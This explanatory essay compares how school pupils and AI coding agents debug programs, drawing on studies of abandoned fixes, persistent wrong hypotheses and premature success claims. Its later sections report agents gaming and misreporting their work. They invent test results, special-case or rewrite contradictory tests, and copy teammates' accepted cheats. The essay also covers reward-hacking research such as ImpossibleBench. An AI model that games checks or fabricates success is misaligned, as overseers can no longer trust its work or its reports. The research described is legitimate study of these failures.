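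The agent takes these steps without knowing that its patch already passes the hidden tests. At step 9, it may have exactly the same evidence as an agent with a plausible wrong patch, and both have to look for more. The steps look wasteful in hindsight because a patch that passes the hidden tests cannot become more correct by the benchmark's standard.

By a rough estimate from the table, of 100 GPT-6 Luna runs that reach a correct patch at some point, 80 would end correct if the agent always stopped after its first source edit. When it continued, 96 ended correct. In every row, continuing gained more correct patches than it lost. Stopping each run at its first correct patch would leave all 100 correct, but identifying that patch would require the hidden tests.

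Mehtiyev and Assunção also found that agents which devoted more of their steps to testing tended to solve more tasks (a correlation of +0.50 across 19 agents). Like the correlations for early editing, this one may partly reflect better models. One exception was an agent that combined the Trae scaffold with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, which solved 78% of tasks with almost no testing.

Checking a patch usually harms it only through an edit that follows, since running a test leaves the source code unchanged. An agent may make such an edit because its own test was wrong, or because a test failed for a reason unrelated to the patch. A pupil who fixes line 2 of the box program and still sees a message about line 6 is in much the same position. Cim and colleagues do not report what agents saw just before they broke a correct patch, but because their method saves every version, a researcher could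 find out.

### Whether a lost patch shows a lost hypothesis

An agent that destroys a correct fix may not have changed its mind about the bug. In the django-15277 run, Qwen3-32B lost its correct patch while trying to make the same repair a second time. Its later edit followed the same idea about the bug, so it appears to have kept its hypothesis and lost only the code. The agent may have forgotten that it had already made the change, or may have wanted to write it differently.

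The evidence from django-15098 is less clear. Django can put a language code at the start of a web address, as in `/en-us/`. A-hông reported in *Internationalisation didn't support language locale containing both script and region* that this did not work for codes such as `en-latn-us`, which means US English in Latin script. Django uses a text pattern to read the code from the address, as Debian's copy of Django's *trans_real.py* shows. A specific hypothesis would be that the pattern allows only one part after the language, so it accepts `en-us` but not `en-latn-us`.

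The developers' fix for django-15098 changed two lines in one file, and human reviewers estimated the task would take between 15 minutes and an hour. It is one of the 12 tasks with short fixes that all 19 agents in Mehtiyev and Assunção's study failed. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined the best agent's work on each task and concluded that in ten, the agent had misjudged where in the design the repair belonged or how far it should go. They gave the cause of the django-15098 failure as "Abandoned correct fix" and classed it as a failure of behaviour.

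That label describes only what happened to the code. The agent may have decided that the pattern was not the cause. It may just as well have kept the diagnosis and rejected its own implementation of the fix, perhaps because a test failed or another solution looked neater.

The agent's next actions would help separate these explanations. If it had given up the diagnosis, it should have investigated other code and named a different cause in its reasoning. If it had only rejected the wording, it should have returned to the pattern and tried another version. Neither sign is conclusive, since an agent may look at other code to check a fix it has not abandoned.

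Evidence of agents dropping a correct diagnosis before testing it is even scarcer. The closest example in Kim and colleagues' study is a group of PolyBench runs in which the agent read the right file but never edited it. Kim and colleagues read ten of these runs on Python tasks. In four, the agent opened the file several times, wrote scripts to reproduce the bug and submitted an empty or unrelated patch. In the other six, it read the file about five times on average, then decided that the fix belonged in a neighbouring part of the project. For instance, one agent edited the file for a particular type of database when the bug was in the file that handles database queries.

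An agent that rereads a file five times may well suspect that the bug is there, but it may also be looking for something else. Kim and colleagues did not measure hypotheses directly. To count dropped diagnoses, researchers would have to find where an agent names the correct cause and check whether it then runs a test or makes an edit based on that diagnosis.

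## Holding on to a wrong hypothesis

Persisting in a wrong hypothesis, the opposite of giving up a correct one, means continuing to act on a mistaken belief about a fault after seeing evidence that should have changed it. In the box program, a pupil who reads that `depth` is not defined might decide that the name is misspelled. The names on lines 2 and 4 match, which rules this out, so a pupil who has both lines on the screen and keeps retyping the name is persisting in a wrong hypothesis.

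The same pupil can make both errors. Suppose the pupil moves `depth = 25` to the top, then undoes the change because the message about line 6 stayed the same. When Python later reports an error about `depth`, the pupil thinks the order of the lines has already been ruled out and settles on spelling as the cause. The pupil has given too much weight to a message that had nothing to do with the order, and too little to the fact that the two words plainly match.

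Persistence is often sensible, since a debugger who changed theory after every failed edit would make little progress. It becomes an error only if contrary evidence was available, and even then the evidence may count against the edit rather than the theory. For example, a pupil who correctly suspects the order of the lines might reverse line 2 to `depth = height` and get the same error about `height`. The pupil should then keep the diagnosis and try another repair.

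### Programmers who trusted their first guess

In *Expertise in debugging computer programs*, Vessey (1985) recorded 16 programmers thinking aloud as they searched for one logical error. The COBOL program printed a sales report that should show each branch, salesperson and customer number only when it changed. Vessey had removed an instruction that reset a marker after such a change, so some numbers were repeated on consecutive lines. The programmers worked from printouts of the program, its input, and the correct and faulty reports, and could not run anything.

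Nine of the programmers stated a total of 19 hypotheses, nine of which were that the program did not clear the printed line before filling it again. The faulty report already contradicted this hypothesis, because it showed the first customer's number only once, and an uncleared line would have repeated that number too. The program also contained an instruction to clear the line.

Four programmers stated a hypothesis early and were so sure of it that they did not work out how the program worked or did not check their proposed change. Three of them missed signs that they might be wrong. Two kept offering changes in the hope that one would be right, and left the researcher to accept or reject them. In this approach, which Vessey calls depth-first, the programmer follows one suspicion and drops it only when forced to. In a breadth-first search, the programmer keeps considering other possible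 causes while learning how the program works.

Vessey classed all four as novices. The experts' first guesses were no better than the novices', and only one programmer, an expert, stated the correct hypothesis. The difference was that the experts were less committed to their guesses, so they could still take in new information.

All 16 people in the study, including the "novices", were working programmers at a government computer centre in Brisbane. Vessey classified them from the recordings by how often they switched activity, rechecked the problem or jumped to another part of the material. The eight who worked most smoothly were classed as experts, and they took 15 minutes 40 seconds on average, compared with 28 minutes for the others. A conference paper of the same year, also called *Expertise in Debugging Computer Programs* (Vessey, 1985), gives each person's experience. The fastest,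 an expert, had been a programmer for two weeks. The four who clung to their hypotheses had between two weeks' and three years' experience, so there is no sign in the study that the habit disappears with time in the job.

The comparison is also partly circular, because a programmer who proposes a wrong repair has to go back to the problem, which itself counted as a sign of a novice. The "breadth-first" label covered everyone outside the group of four, including people who had stated no hypothesis. Being breadth-first did not guarantee speed either. One novice outside the group of four found the fault in 13.5 minutes but needed another 25 to convince himself, because he had not yet understood how the program fitted together.

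*Debugging Behaviour of Embedded-Software Developers* (Arafa, Solomon and colleagues, 2017) studied 14 students whose experience was between that of first-year novices and professionals. They had taken six programming courses and spent about 2,400 hours in work placements. The students debugged a small operating system running on a circuit board. It had about 3,000 lines and was similar to one they had written.

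In one of the seven bugs, a process received messages but never released the memory they occupied, so the system ran out of memory and stopped responding. The fix required adding two lines, but many students added only one. Ten of the 11 students who tried this bug edited the right function, but only four fixed it, judging by the study's totals (the paper's text gives three). Arafa and colleagues conclude that successful debuggers consider that a bug may have more than one cause.

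The students who added one line had an incomplete hypothesis rather than a wrong one. With one leak left, the system should still have run out of memory eventually. A student who saw this could look for a second leak, or could conclude that the added line was useless and wrongly remove it.

At least one student did leave the faulty function after editing it twice, changed code far from the bug, and then switched between the right function and other places four more times. Arafa and colleagues call this "ping-pong" behaviour and report that six of the eight attempts with it failed (75%). From their totals, 23 of the 39 attempts without it also failed (59%). With only eight ping-pong attempts, that difference could easily be chance.

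Neither study tested people in their first year of programming, for whom the evidence is less direct. For example, Whalley and colleagues reviewed earlier work in which less successful students pursued only one or two possible causes.

### Agents that repair the wrong problem

Zhao and colleagues studied Terminal-Bench runs by seven models from 2025. In each failed run, they marked the point after which the agent never got back on course, recorded what it mainly did from then on, and counted all the remaining steps as wasted.

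| Main behaviour after that point | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that cannot change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |
| Gives up | 18% | 4% | 2 |

The agents that repaired the wrong problem had noticed that something was wrong. They kept trying repairs that were each plausible but aimed at the wrong cause, so they seem to have changed their edits when they should have changed their diagnosis. The label does not show whether an agent held one wrong diagnosis throughout or went through several. Agents that repeated the same approach did not even change their edits.

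Zhao and colleagues call these runs unrecoverable because the agent never recovered, so a run in which it corrected its diagnosis at the last moment would have counted as a success. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent also made at least one error and recovered from it, so mistakes alone did not separate failures from successes. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, while failed attempts took 12.

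For part of a typical failed run, the agent had little reason to change its mind. Half of the decisive errors had happened by step 7, and half of the runs were past recovery by about step 12. In runs where a visible sign of trouble appeared, it typically came at about step 16. Before then, an agent that held on to a wrong hypothesis may not have been ignoring evidence against it.

The November study in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) looked directly for contrary evidence in 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. Most of the tasks were questions that the agents had to answer by searching the web, reading files or running code, so the study is not confined to coding. A Claude model read each run in full and recorded whether anything before the failure contradicted the mistaken belief.

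| What happened to the contrary evidence | Runs |
|---|---|
| An agent acted on it | 7 |
| An agent acknowledged it and carried on | 19 |
| An agent received it but never mentioned it | 41 |
| None of these | 1 |
| All runs with contrary evidence | 68 |

In 32 of the 68 runs, the evidence was already available when the error began. In one case where the evidence was acknowledged, an agent responsible for checking noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. Agents responded to trouble in 34 of the 95 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the mistaken belief or its effects. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief behind it, so the agents repeated the same loop in a different form.

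Wang and colleagues also describe a run from outside their sample, in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. Two of the agent's observations showed what had gone wrong, but it never revised its belief that it had asked Alex.

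The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out every run in which an agent noticed the contrary evidence, corrected itself and succeeded. The figure of 7 out of 68 therefore can't be taken as the rate at which agents use such evidence in general. A single model also assigned the labels, and no human checked whether they agreed with them. Still, the study shows that missing information is a poor explanation for many of these failures.

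### First diagnoses in large systems

A benchmark that scores patches cannot easily separate a wrong diagnosis from a bad repair. *DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by asking agents only for the diagnosis. Each of its 120 tasks is a real bug from one of 11 distributed systems, which are programs that run on many cooperating computers. The agent receives the incident report and the pre-fix code, and has to name the passages of code that caused the failure.

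In these results from November 2026, GPT-6 Astra found 86% of the faulty files and 73% of the faulty passages, and Claude Opus 5.5 found 85% and 72%. Fewer than half of the passages each model named were at fault. The wording of the bug report made a large difference. On reports without a usable stack trace (a list of the functions running when the program failed), Astra found 95% of the faulty passages when the text named the faulty function exactly, and 66% when it didn't mention the faulty code.

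Jiang and colleagues take this drop as a sign that agents cannot easily revise early hypotheses. But a vague report would make the search harder even for a debugger with no fixed idea. Their example from ZooKeeper, a system that coordinates groups of servers, is more specific. The report stressed problems with the quorum, the majority of servers that has to agree. Agents often limited their search to the `server/quorum` directory, but the fault was in a file in the parent directory, so their keyword searches could not find it. They arrived at a coherent but wrong diagnosis.

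The agents chose where to look based on their first guess, so they never saw the evidence that could have corrected it. This is different from ignoring contrary evidence. Small differences early in a run can therefore determine the result. Even Astra's answers varied substantially between repeated attempts on 14 of the 120 bugs.

To measure how often agents changed direction, Jiang and colleagues checked 124 runs for "late recovery", where the final diagnosis lies outside the first two source files the agent opened. This happened in 26 runs (21%), including 9 of the 80 successful runs (11%) and 17 of the 44 failed ones (39%). They conclude that agents rarely revise their first hypotheses.

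| Final diagnosis | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Within the first two files opened | 71 | 27 |
| Outside them | 9 | 17 |
| Total | 80 | 44 |

Agents therefore moved on more often in failed runs (39%) than in successful ones. The rate was probably low in successful runs because the bugs were easier, so the agent opened the right file at once and had nothing to revise. The 27 failed runs in the first row are the most likely cases of agents holding on to a wrong hypothesis, but even some of those agents may have changed their minds several times within the same file. In the main experiment, only GPT-5.2-Codex and o4-mini used the scaffold that produced 103 of the 124 runs, so the table probably describes models older than Astra.

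### The right file and the wrong layer

An agent can also understand much of a fault but misjudge which part of the design should change. One example is matplotlib-23476, a Matplotlib bug that appeared on Macs with M1 chips. On a high-resolution screen, Matplotlib doubles a figure's dots per inch for display and stores the original number separately. When a user saved the figure with pickle, Python's system for storing objects so they can be loaded later, Matplotlib saved the doubled number. Loading the figure then doubled it again.

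| Stage | With the bug | With the developers' fix |
|---|---|---|
| The user creates the figure | 200 | 200 |
| Matplotlib doubles the number for the screen | 400 | 400 |
| Matplotlib saves the figure | 400 | 200 |
| The user loads it and Matplotlib doubles the number | 800 | 400 |

The developers' fix takes three lines and restores the original number just before saving. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined the best of their 19 agents on this task. They report that it found the right file and understood the doubling, but then spent its 61-step run trying to prevent the doubling and edited four files that deal with display.

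There was evidence against this approach, and it suggested that the fault was in the saving step. Matplotlib doubles the number on purpose, and figures looked right until somebody saved and reloaded them. Matplotlib also stores the original number, a further clue that the doubled value was only meant for the screen. But the agents' patches on these tasks passed the tests that the agents themselves chose, so this agent probably saw no failing test that would have made it reconsider.

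Like django-15098, this task is one of the 12 with short fixes that none of the agents solved, although human reviewers had expected it to take less than 15 minutes. The best agent found the right file in all 12 tasks and edited it in 10. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute ten of the failures to misjudging the design. In several of these, the agent changed code that used a faulty value, whereas the developers changed the code that produced it. In django-10999, the agent appears to have adopted the repair suggested in the bug report, but the developers redesigned the code. The other two failures were django-15098 and one caused by a gap in the agent's knowledge of the typesetting language TeX.

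These ten cases show wrong judgements more clearly than persistence, because the study compared the agent's final patch with the reference patch. An agent could have considered the right layer and rejected it, or never thought of it. Some of the twelve tasks may also have unfair tests, since OpenAI found many when it audited difficult tasks from this benchmark. On the unsolved tasks, a patch had to make an average of 2.4 failing tests pass, compared with 1.2 on 25 similarly short tasks that every agent solved. Mehtiyev and Assunção published their results in April 2026, and stronger models released since then may solve some of the twelve.

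### Solutions that agents saw and did not use

In a more artificial experiment, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) ensured that useful evidence was available. For *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, they placed the complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to come across it. On Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, the solution was in a file called `solution.sh` in the working directory. On AppWorld, where agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps, it was available through a command described as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

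The models were gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning with extra training on terminal tasks. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest value among the three.

| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it opened or used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

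The agents that passed over a file labelled as the solution had not necessarily formed a wrong hypothesis, so they were not strictly persisting in one. But using that file and dropping a wrong hypothesis both require an agent to notice something it was not looking for and change its plan. An agent that passes over a labelled solution may well pass over a subtler sign that its diagnosis is wrong.

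There is little evidence for the rival explanation that the agents recognised the solution and declined to cheat. When an agent saw a solution but did not use it, Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 read the agent's reasoning from the next three turns. No agent rejected the solution as a trap, and agents stated a preference for their own approach in at most 5% of cases. On SWE-bench Verified, the reasoning did not mention the solution in about 97% of cases or more. This evidence is incomplete because it relies on the agents' written reasoning.

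Changing the file's name gives a stronger test. gpt-oss-120b opened the solution in 37.5% of Terminal-Bench runs when it was in `README.md`, a file that agents commonly open and whose name doesn't suggest cheating, and in 37.1% when it was in `solution.sh`. If the agent had left `solution.sh` alone mainly to avoid cheating, it should have opened `README.md` much more often.

How often agents used the solution also depended on factors that should matter little to an agent that objected on principle. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used it in 11% of runs at low reasoning effort and 37% at high effort. On SWE-bench Verified, giving the same model a dedicated file-editing tool reduced use from 17% to 11%, although the agent solved more tasks. Engländer and colleagues suspect that the tool encourages an agent to start editing in a familiar way before examining its surroundings.

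In another version, when the agent first saw the file, the scaffold added a message prompting the agent to consider whether anything it had observed might be relevant. Use of the file rose from 37% to 53%. An explicit instruction to find and run the file raised use to 95%, but this is weaker evidence against the rival explanation, because the instruction also gave the agent permission to run it.

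A refusal to cheat explains little of the behaviour on Terminal-Bench. This is less certain for AppWorld, where the command was openly a way to get the answer and Engländer and colleagues did not test a neutral name for it. More reasoning made almost no difference on AppWorld, where gpt-oss-120b used the command in 0.5% of runs even at high effort.

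## Declaring a bug fixed when it is not

A false report that a bug is fixed can have four causes. The table shows each one for a pupil who tells a teacher that the box program works.

| Kind of false report | What the pupil did | What the pupil has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Thought a volume was the sum of the three measurements, changed line 5 to match, worked out 100 by hand and saw the program print 100 | Nothing. The check agreed with the mistake. |
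| Claim without a check | Reversed line 2 to `depth = height` and handed the program in without running it | That they have not run it |
| Fix for the visible case only | Replaced line 2 with `height = 25`, which is right for this box but not for a deeper one | Possibly nothing. The pupil may think the exercise is only about this box. |
| Invented evidence | Said that the program had printed 31,250 without seeing it do so | That they never saw the result |

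None of the four requires the pupil to know that the work has failed. Even a pupil who invents a result may believe the program is right and not bother to run it. A pupil who knows the program is wrong and still reports success is lying, and will probably need a special case or invented evidence to hide the failure.

Agents are harder to judge because a language model can write a test result the same way it writes any other text, so an invented result doesn't prove that the model registered it as false. Better evidence would be reasoning in which the agent states that the task has failed, or code that makes sense only if its author knew the right answer.

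### Pupils' repairs and self-ratings

In Gale and Sentance's study, 30 of the 73 pupils (41%) hard-coded at least one repair. A pupil they call Frida did so in the box exercise. On her third and final run, line 2 was `height = 25` and the program printed the right volume.

After the exercises, each pupil rated their own performance on a five-point scale from "extremely unwell" to "extremely well". Gale and Sentance report the ratings of five pupils whose edits they describe.

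| Pupil | Edit | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|
| Beth | Deleted a faulty line, so the game could no longer correctly announce a win for Player 2 | Extremely well |
| Kai | Made three early changes that had no effect | Well |
| Leandro | Added a stray colon to a line that was already faulty | OK |
| Frida | Hard-coded the height of the box | Extremely unwell |
| Bukayo | Put a missing quotation mark in the wrong place, which would make the program print the word "volume" | Extremely unwell |

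Beth's case is the clearest mismatch, since she never undid the deletion. When she made it, the last line of the program still gave the winner as "neither", whatever the players had chosen. Checking the output of one game that somebody had won would have shown her the program was wrong. Frida, whose program at least printed the right number, gave herself the lowest rating.

Each rating covered all the exercises, so Beth may have done better on the others. Gale and Sentance also chose these pupils to illustrate kinds of edit, and five cases are too few to show how well pupils in general judged their own work. Working programmers can be overconfident too. Some in Vessey's 1985 study were so sure of an early hypothesis that they did not check the change they proposed.

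Twenty-six pupils (36%) left at least one error in every exercise they attempted, but they did not necessarily think they had finished. They could move on whenever they wished, and some must have known their program was still broken, because it stopped with an error message.

The errors left in each exercise give a rough idea of how many pupils could have mistaken a faulty program for a correct one. Of the 180 attempts that ended with a faulty program, between 53 and 87 had only logical errors, which the pupil could easily have missed.

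Pupils often created this situation themselves. In 182 attempts, a pupil's fix for another type of error added a logical error, as Bukayo's did. The final program had a logical error in 124 of these attempts (68%), though Gale and Sentance did not track whether it was the same one.

### Agents that finish without checking

Shu and colleagues searched their 2,500 runs by models from early 2026 for cases where the agent claimed to be finished without a passing test. They flagged a run if the agent's final text contained a word such as "fixed", "done" or "resolved" and no test command had succeeded since the agent last changed the source code. They flagged 7.6% of successful runs and 9.5% of failed ones.

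Since successful runs were more common, these percentages amount to about 138 successes and 65 failures. Roughly two-thirds of the unsupported claims were therefore true. On the harder SWE-bench Pro tasks, the rule matched 5.4% of runs and matched successful runs slightly more often than failed ones, so an unsupported claim is a poor sign of failure.

The rule may also miss many checks. About 38% of runs on the main benchmark had a recognisable test command near the end, but Shu and colleagues detected a passing test in only 1.4% to 4.4% of runs, depending on the model and scaffold. If their software seldom recognised a passing test, the 7.6% and 9.5% may depend more on how agents worded their final messages than on whether they had checked anything.

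In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite problem, runs that passed the hidden tests after poor work. They used eight models, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, in the OpenHands scaffold. For each of 47 tasks, they merged several successful runs into a map of known routes to a solution. They scored every other run on how well it matched the map and how steadily it moved from reading to editing to testing.

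Sahoo and colleagues call a passing run a "Lucky Pass" if it scored below a fixed cut-off, as 122 of 1,136 passing runs (10.7%) did. They based the cut-off on the score that best separated passing from failing runs in a pilot study, so a Lucky Pass is roughly a successful run that looks like a failed one.

| Type of Lucky Pass | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Brute-force convergence | 42 | Repeated, poorly ordered attempts until one worked |
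| Incomplete implementation | 41 | A partial fix that passed because the tests had gaps |
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | A short run with no checking |
| Divergent but valid | 15 | An unusual but legitimate approach |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | A very long, unfocused run |

The divergent runs do not seem deficient, and leaving them out lowers the share to 9.4%. The incomplete and unverified runs, which make up about 5% of all passes, are the most relevant to false reports. An agent that stops after an incomplete fix has declared success too early, and its fix has still passed the benchmark. But Sahoo and colleagues identified these runs by how little of the known routes they covered, so a shorter repair that was completely correct could have received the same label.

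Better models did not always have a lower rate of Lucky Passes. The rate was 23.2% for GPT-4.1 and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, but 18.7% for the newer Claude Opus 4.6, which produced a disproportionate number of the unverified passes.

*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.5 had to add a feature to cattrs, a Python library that turns plain data into typed objects. Developers can supply their own conversion functions, called hooks, and the agent wrote that its new code would still use them. One well-chosen check showed that this assumption was unjustified.

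A second agent reviewed the work by supplying a hook that ignored its input and always returned 999, a value that could only have come from the hook. The library's existing method correctly returned 999. The new method returned 1, the value in the input, so it had bypassed the hook. An ordinary test might have missed this, because 1 looks like a valid conversion.

### Fabricated success in failed runs

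Zhao and colleagues' Terminal-Bench study used models from 2025 and included 1,184 failed runs. In 26% of these failed runs, the agent fabricated success by claiming a result or a finished task and supporting the claim with fake evidence. Fabrication was the agent's main activity after the point of no recovery in only 15% of failed runs, because agents often combined it with something else, such as repeating a failed approach.

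In 84% of cases, the fabrication began at or after the point of no recovery, with the median exactly at that point. Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents fabricate because they have failed, rather than the other way round.

The timing fits that conclusion, but inventing a result may also sometimes have ended the agent's chance of recovery. The annotators placed the point of no recovery in hindsight, and an agent that invents a result has little reason to keep working on the real one. Researchers could test this by restarting such runs one step earlier, preventing the fabrication, and counting how many agents then solve the task.

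The 26% does not show how many agents knew that they had failed. Visible signs of trouble typically appeared after the point of no recovery, so some agents may have invented evidence before seeing any such sign. They may have been skipping a tedious step rather than covering up a failure.

### Fixes written for the tests

An agent that can see the tests can write code to pass them without fixing the bug. To measure this, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests of existing benchmarks so that they contradict the written task. In the simplest example, the task is to write a function that recognises prime numbers, but an altered test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. A program that does the written task correctly cannot pass the altered tests, so an agent that passes them has cheated.

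The agents could read and edit the tests and had up to ten attempts. They were instructed not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the task. GPT-5 still cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value was wrong, and on 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. It cheated on only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems with one wrong value.

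Zhong and colleagues found four ways that agents passed tests without solving the task. Some agents rewrote the tests, and others special-cased them, for example with a line that returns "not prime" when the number is 7. Others redefined equality so that any answer counted as equal to the expected one, or counted how often the test had called a function and changed the answer accordingly. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly rewrote the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

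We can infer more from the special case for 7 than from a wrong answer. The rest of the function still recognises primes correctly, so whatever produced the code had the right rule available and made an exception for the tested number. We can't infer the same from Frida's `height = 25`, because a pupil who had never thought about other boxes might also write it.

These rates come from tasks where honest success was impossible, so they do not measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. They also varied a lot with the instructions and the available options. All the figures below are for contradictory tests.

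| Change | Model and tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, short problems | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Claude Opus 4.1, SWE-bench | 55% | 50% |
| An option to end the run by flagging the task for a human | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
| An option to end the run by flagging the task for a human | o3, SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |

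The flagging option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. But the two OpenAI models seem to have done much of their cheating because they had no other way to finish. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost nothing, but the agents then solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks.

Figures from April 2026 are lower. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, and on 20.0% when the prompt discouraged cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% and 37.5%. The problems may differ from those in *ImpossibleBench*, so only the comparison between the two models is reliable.

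Agents also tailor code to tests even when the tests are correct. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls this visible-test overfitting and gives an example from Carbon, a date library for PHP. An agent added a condition to its code because a visible test used a particular configuration, so the patch could fail for users with a different one.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the same problem by giving agents a written specification and visible tests that exercised each feature separately. Held-out tests then used the features in combination. Every frontier agent passed nearly all the visible tests but scored lower on the held-out ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. The paper treats this gap as a measure of reward hacking, or earning a good score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. But an agent that honestly tried and failed to make the features work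 together would also produce a gap. So would Frida's program, which passes for a depth of 25 and fails for 30.

### The influence of a teammate's accepted cheat

An agent that rarely exploits tests on its own may do so after seeing another agent get away with it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that each had one faulty test. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy that test, but an honest agent could submit correct code that failed it or report the fault.

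Only 7% of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model, broke this rule when working alone. Other Luna agents worked in teams and could read a file of their teammates' submissions, in which code that had passed the tests was labelled "accepted". Among agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

An accepted cheat could influence an agent by suggesting that cheating is allowed or by showing how to do it. Vaid separated these effects by showing agents the same cheat with different labels. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents were told that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so apparent permission matters, but 68% is still far above the rate for agents working alone. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. The agents seem to have found the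 working code useful even with a warning attached.

Agents could also infer permission to cheat without seeing an example of cheating. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. This may be the study's most ordinary condition, since many real projects accept code on that basis.

Claude Opus 5.5, however, never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so it had evidently seen the opportunity to cheat and not taken it. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the study does not show how often cheating would start and spread in a working team of agents.

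### Whether hard-coding and test exploitation are the same act

Frida's repair and an agent's special case both give the expected answer for a known input and ignore other inputs. But the exercise described a box 25 cm high, and Frida's program gave the right volume for that box. In *ImpossibleBench*, the agent could pass the test only by violating the written task, which it had been told not to do.

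Frida's repair more closely resembles visible-test overfitting, since the tests are correct and the repair fails to generalise. Rewriting the tests also has a human parallel. In the study by Barik and colleagues, many students dealt with a misspelt method name by deleting the annotation that made the compiler check it. Those students probably thought they were repairing the program, which is harder to believe of an agent that has read an instruction to leave the tests alone.

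Unlike the pupils, many coding models have been trained by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when its code passes the tests. A special case that passes earns the same reward as a real repair, so the training makes both more likely. At Anthropic, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to exploit tests, trained it on real coding environments from the company's production work, and found that it learned to exploit the tests. The experiment shows that such training can produce this behaviour, but not how often it would do so without the supplied information.

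School also rewards right answers, and pupils may have learned that teachers look at the output and tick it. But Gale and Sentance's exercises had no marks or tests to pass, so hard-coding gained the pupils only a program that appeared to work. A fairer comparison would give pupils an automatic marker with one wrong expected answer and a button for reporting mistakes. Some would probably write a special case to get the tick, and researchers could count how many pupils reported the fault instead.

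## Whether the same behaviour has the same cause

Frida's hard-coded repair and an agent's special case for the number 7 look alike in the code, but the agent may have learned the habit from training rewards that no pupil received. Any other pattern that novices and agents share could also have two different causes. People who expect lessons about novices to hold for agents are relying on an argument by analogy. For random edits, it runs as follows:

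1. Novices make random edits.
2. They do so because they lack knowledge of the language, or a method for testing their ideas.
3. Agents make random edits.
4. They do so for the same reason.
5. So whatever helps novices, or fails to help them, should have much the same effect on agents.

The logs of pupils' work support the claim about novices fairly well, though researchers disagree about how much to attribute to missing knowledge and how much to missing method. The claim about agents fitted GPT-4 better than it fits the models of 2026, which seldom tinker. Even if both groups edited at random, they might do so for different reasons, and a remedy that helped one group might not help the other.

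Removing the supposed cause is a better test than comparing behaviour, but the result can still mislead. A remedy may help novices and agents for unrelated reasons. Running the program after each change, for example, would help almost anyone. A remedy may also fail because nobody used it, in which case the failure is weak evidence about the cause.

### Knowledge that an agent has but does not use

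Two of Gale and Sentance's four barriers, not knowing Python's syntax and feeling embarrassed in front of classmates, hardly apply to agents built on current models, so when an agent guesses, there must be another cause.

The best argument for a shared cause concerns knowledge that a debugger has but does not use. In Zhao and colleagues' Terminal-Bench study, 58% of failed runs went wrong because the agent ignored, forgot or misinterpreted information available to it. This resembles what is called inert knowledge in pupils, where a pupil knows a rule but does not think of it when it is needed.

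A sceptic can object that the pupil's failure and the agent's share only a description. The pupil has to retrieve a rule from memory, perhaps one learned weeks ago in a different exercise. An agent that overlooks a line of its record has that line in its input at the time, so the fault in the model's computation may have nothing in common with forgetting. "Had the information but did not use it" also describes a driver who misses a road sign, so two failures can both fit the description without sharing a cause or a remedy.

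Two systems can still share a cause at one level of description even if they work differently internally, as long as that description predicts what will help. A reminder that adds no new facts should often be enough if a system has the knowledge but isn't using it, and should do nothing if the knowledge is missing. Engländer and colleagues' scaffold gave an agent much the same kind of reminder, and the agent then used the solution file more often, so the similarity is more than verbal in at least some cases.

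But it covers fewer failures than the 58% suggests. More than half of those runs went wrong because the agent relied on a false premise it could have checked with a command, and information an agent could look up is not knowledge it already has. The decisive error clearly involved something the agent had already received, such as a stated requirement or a warning, in only about 23% of failed runs. A few false premises also belong in this group, such as the one about `sudo`, which the agent's own output contradicted. The rest look more like failures of method.

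### What students gained from a debugging procedure

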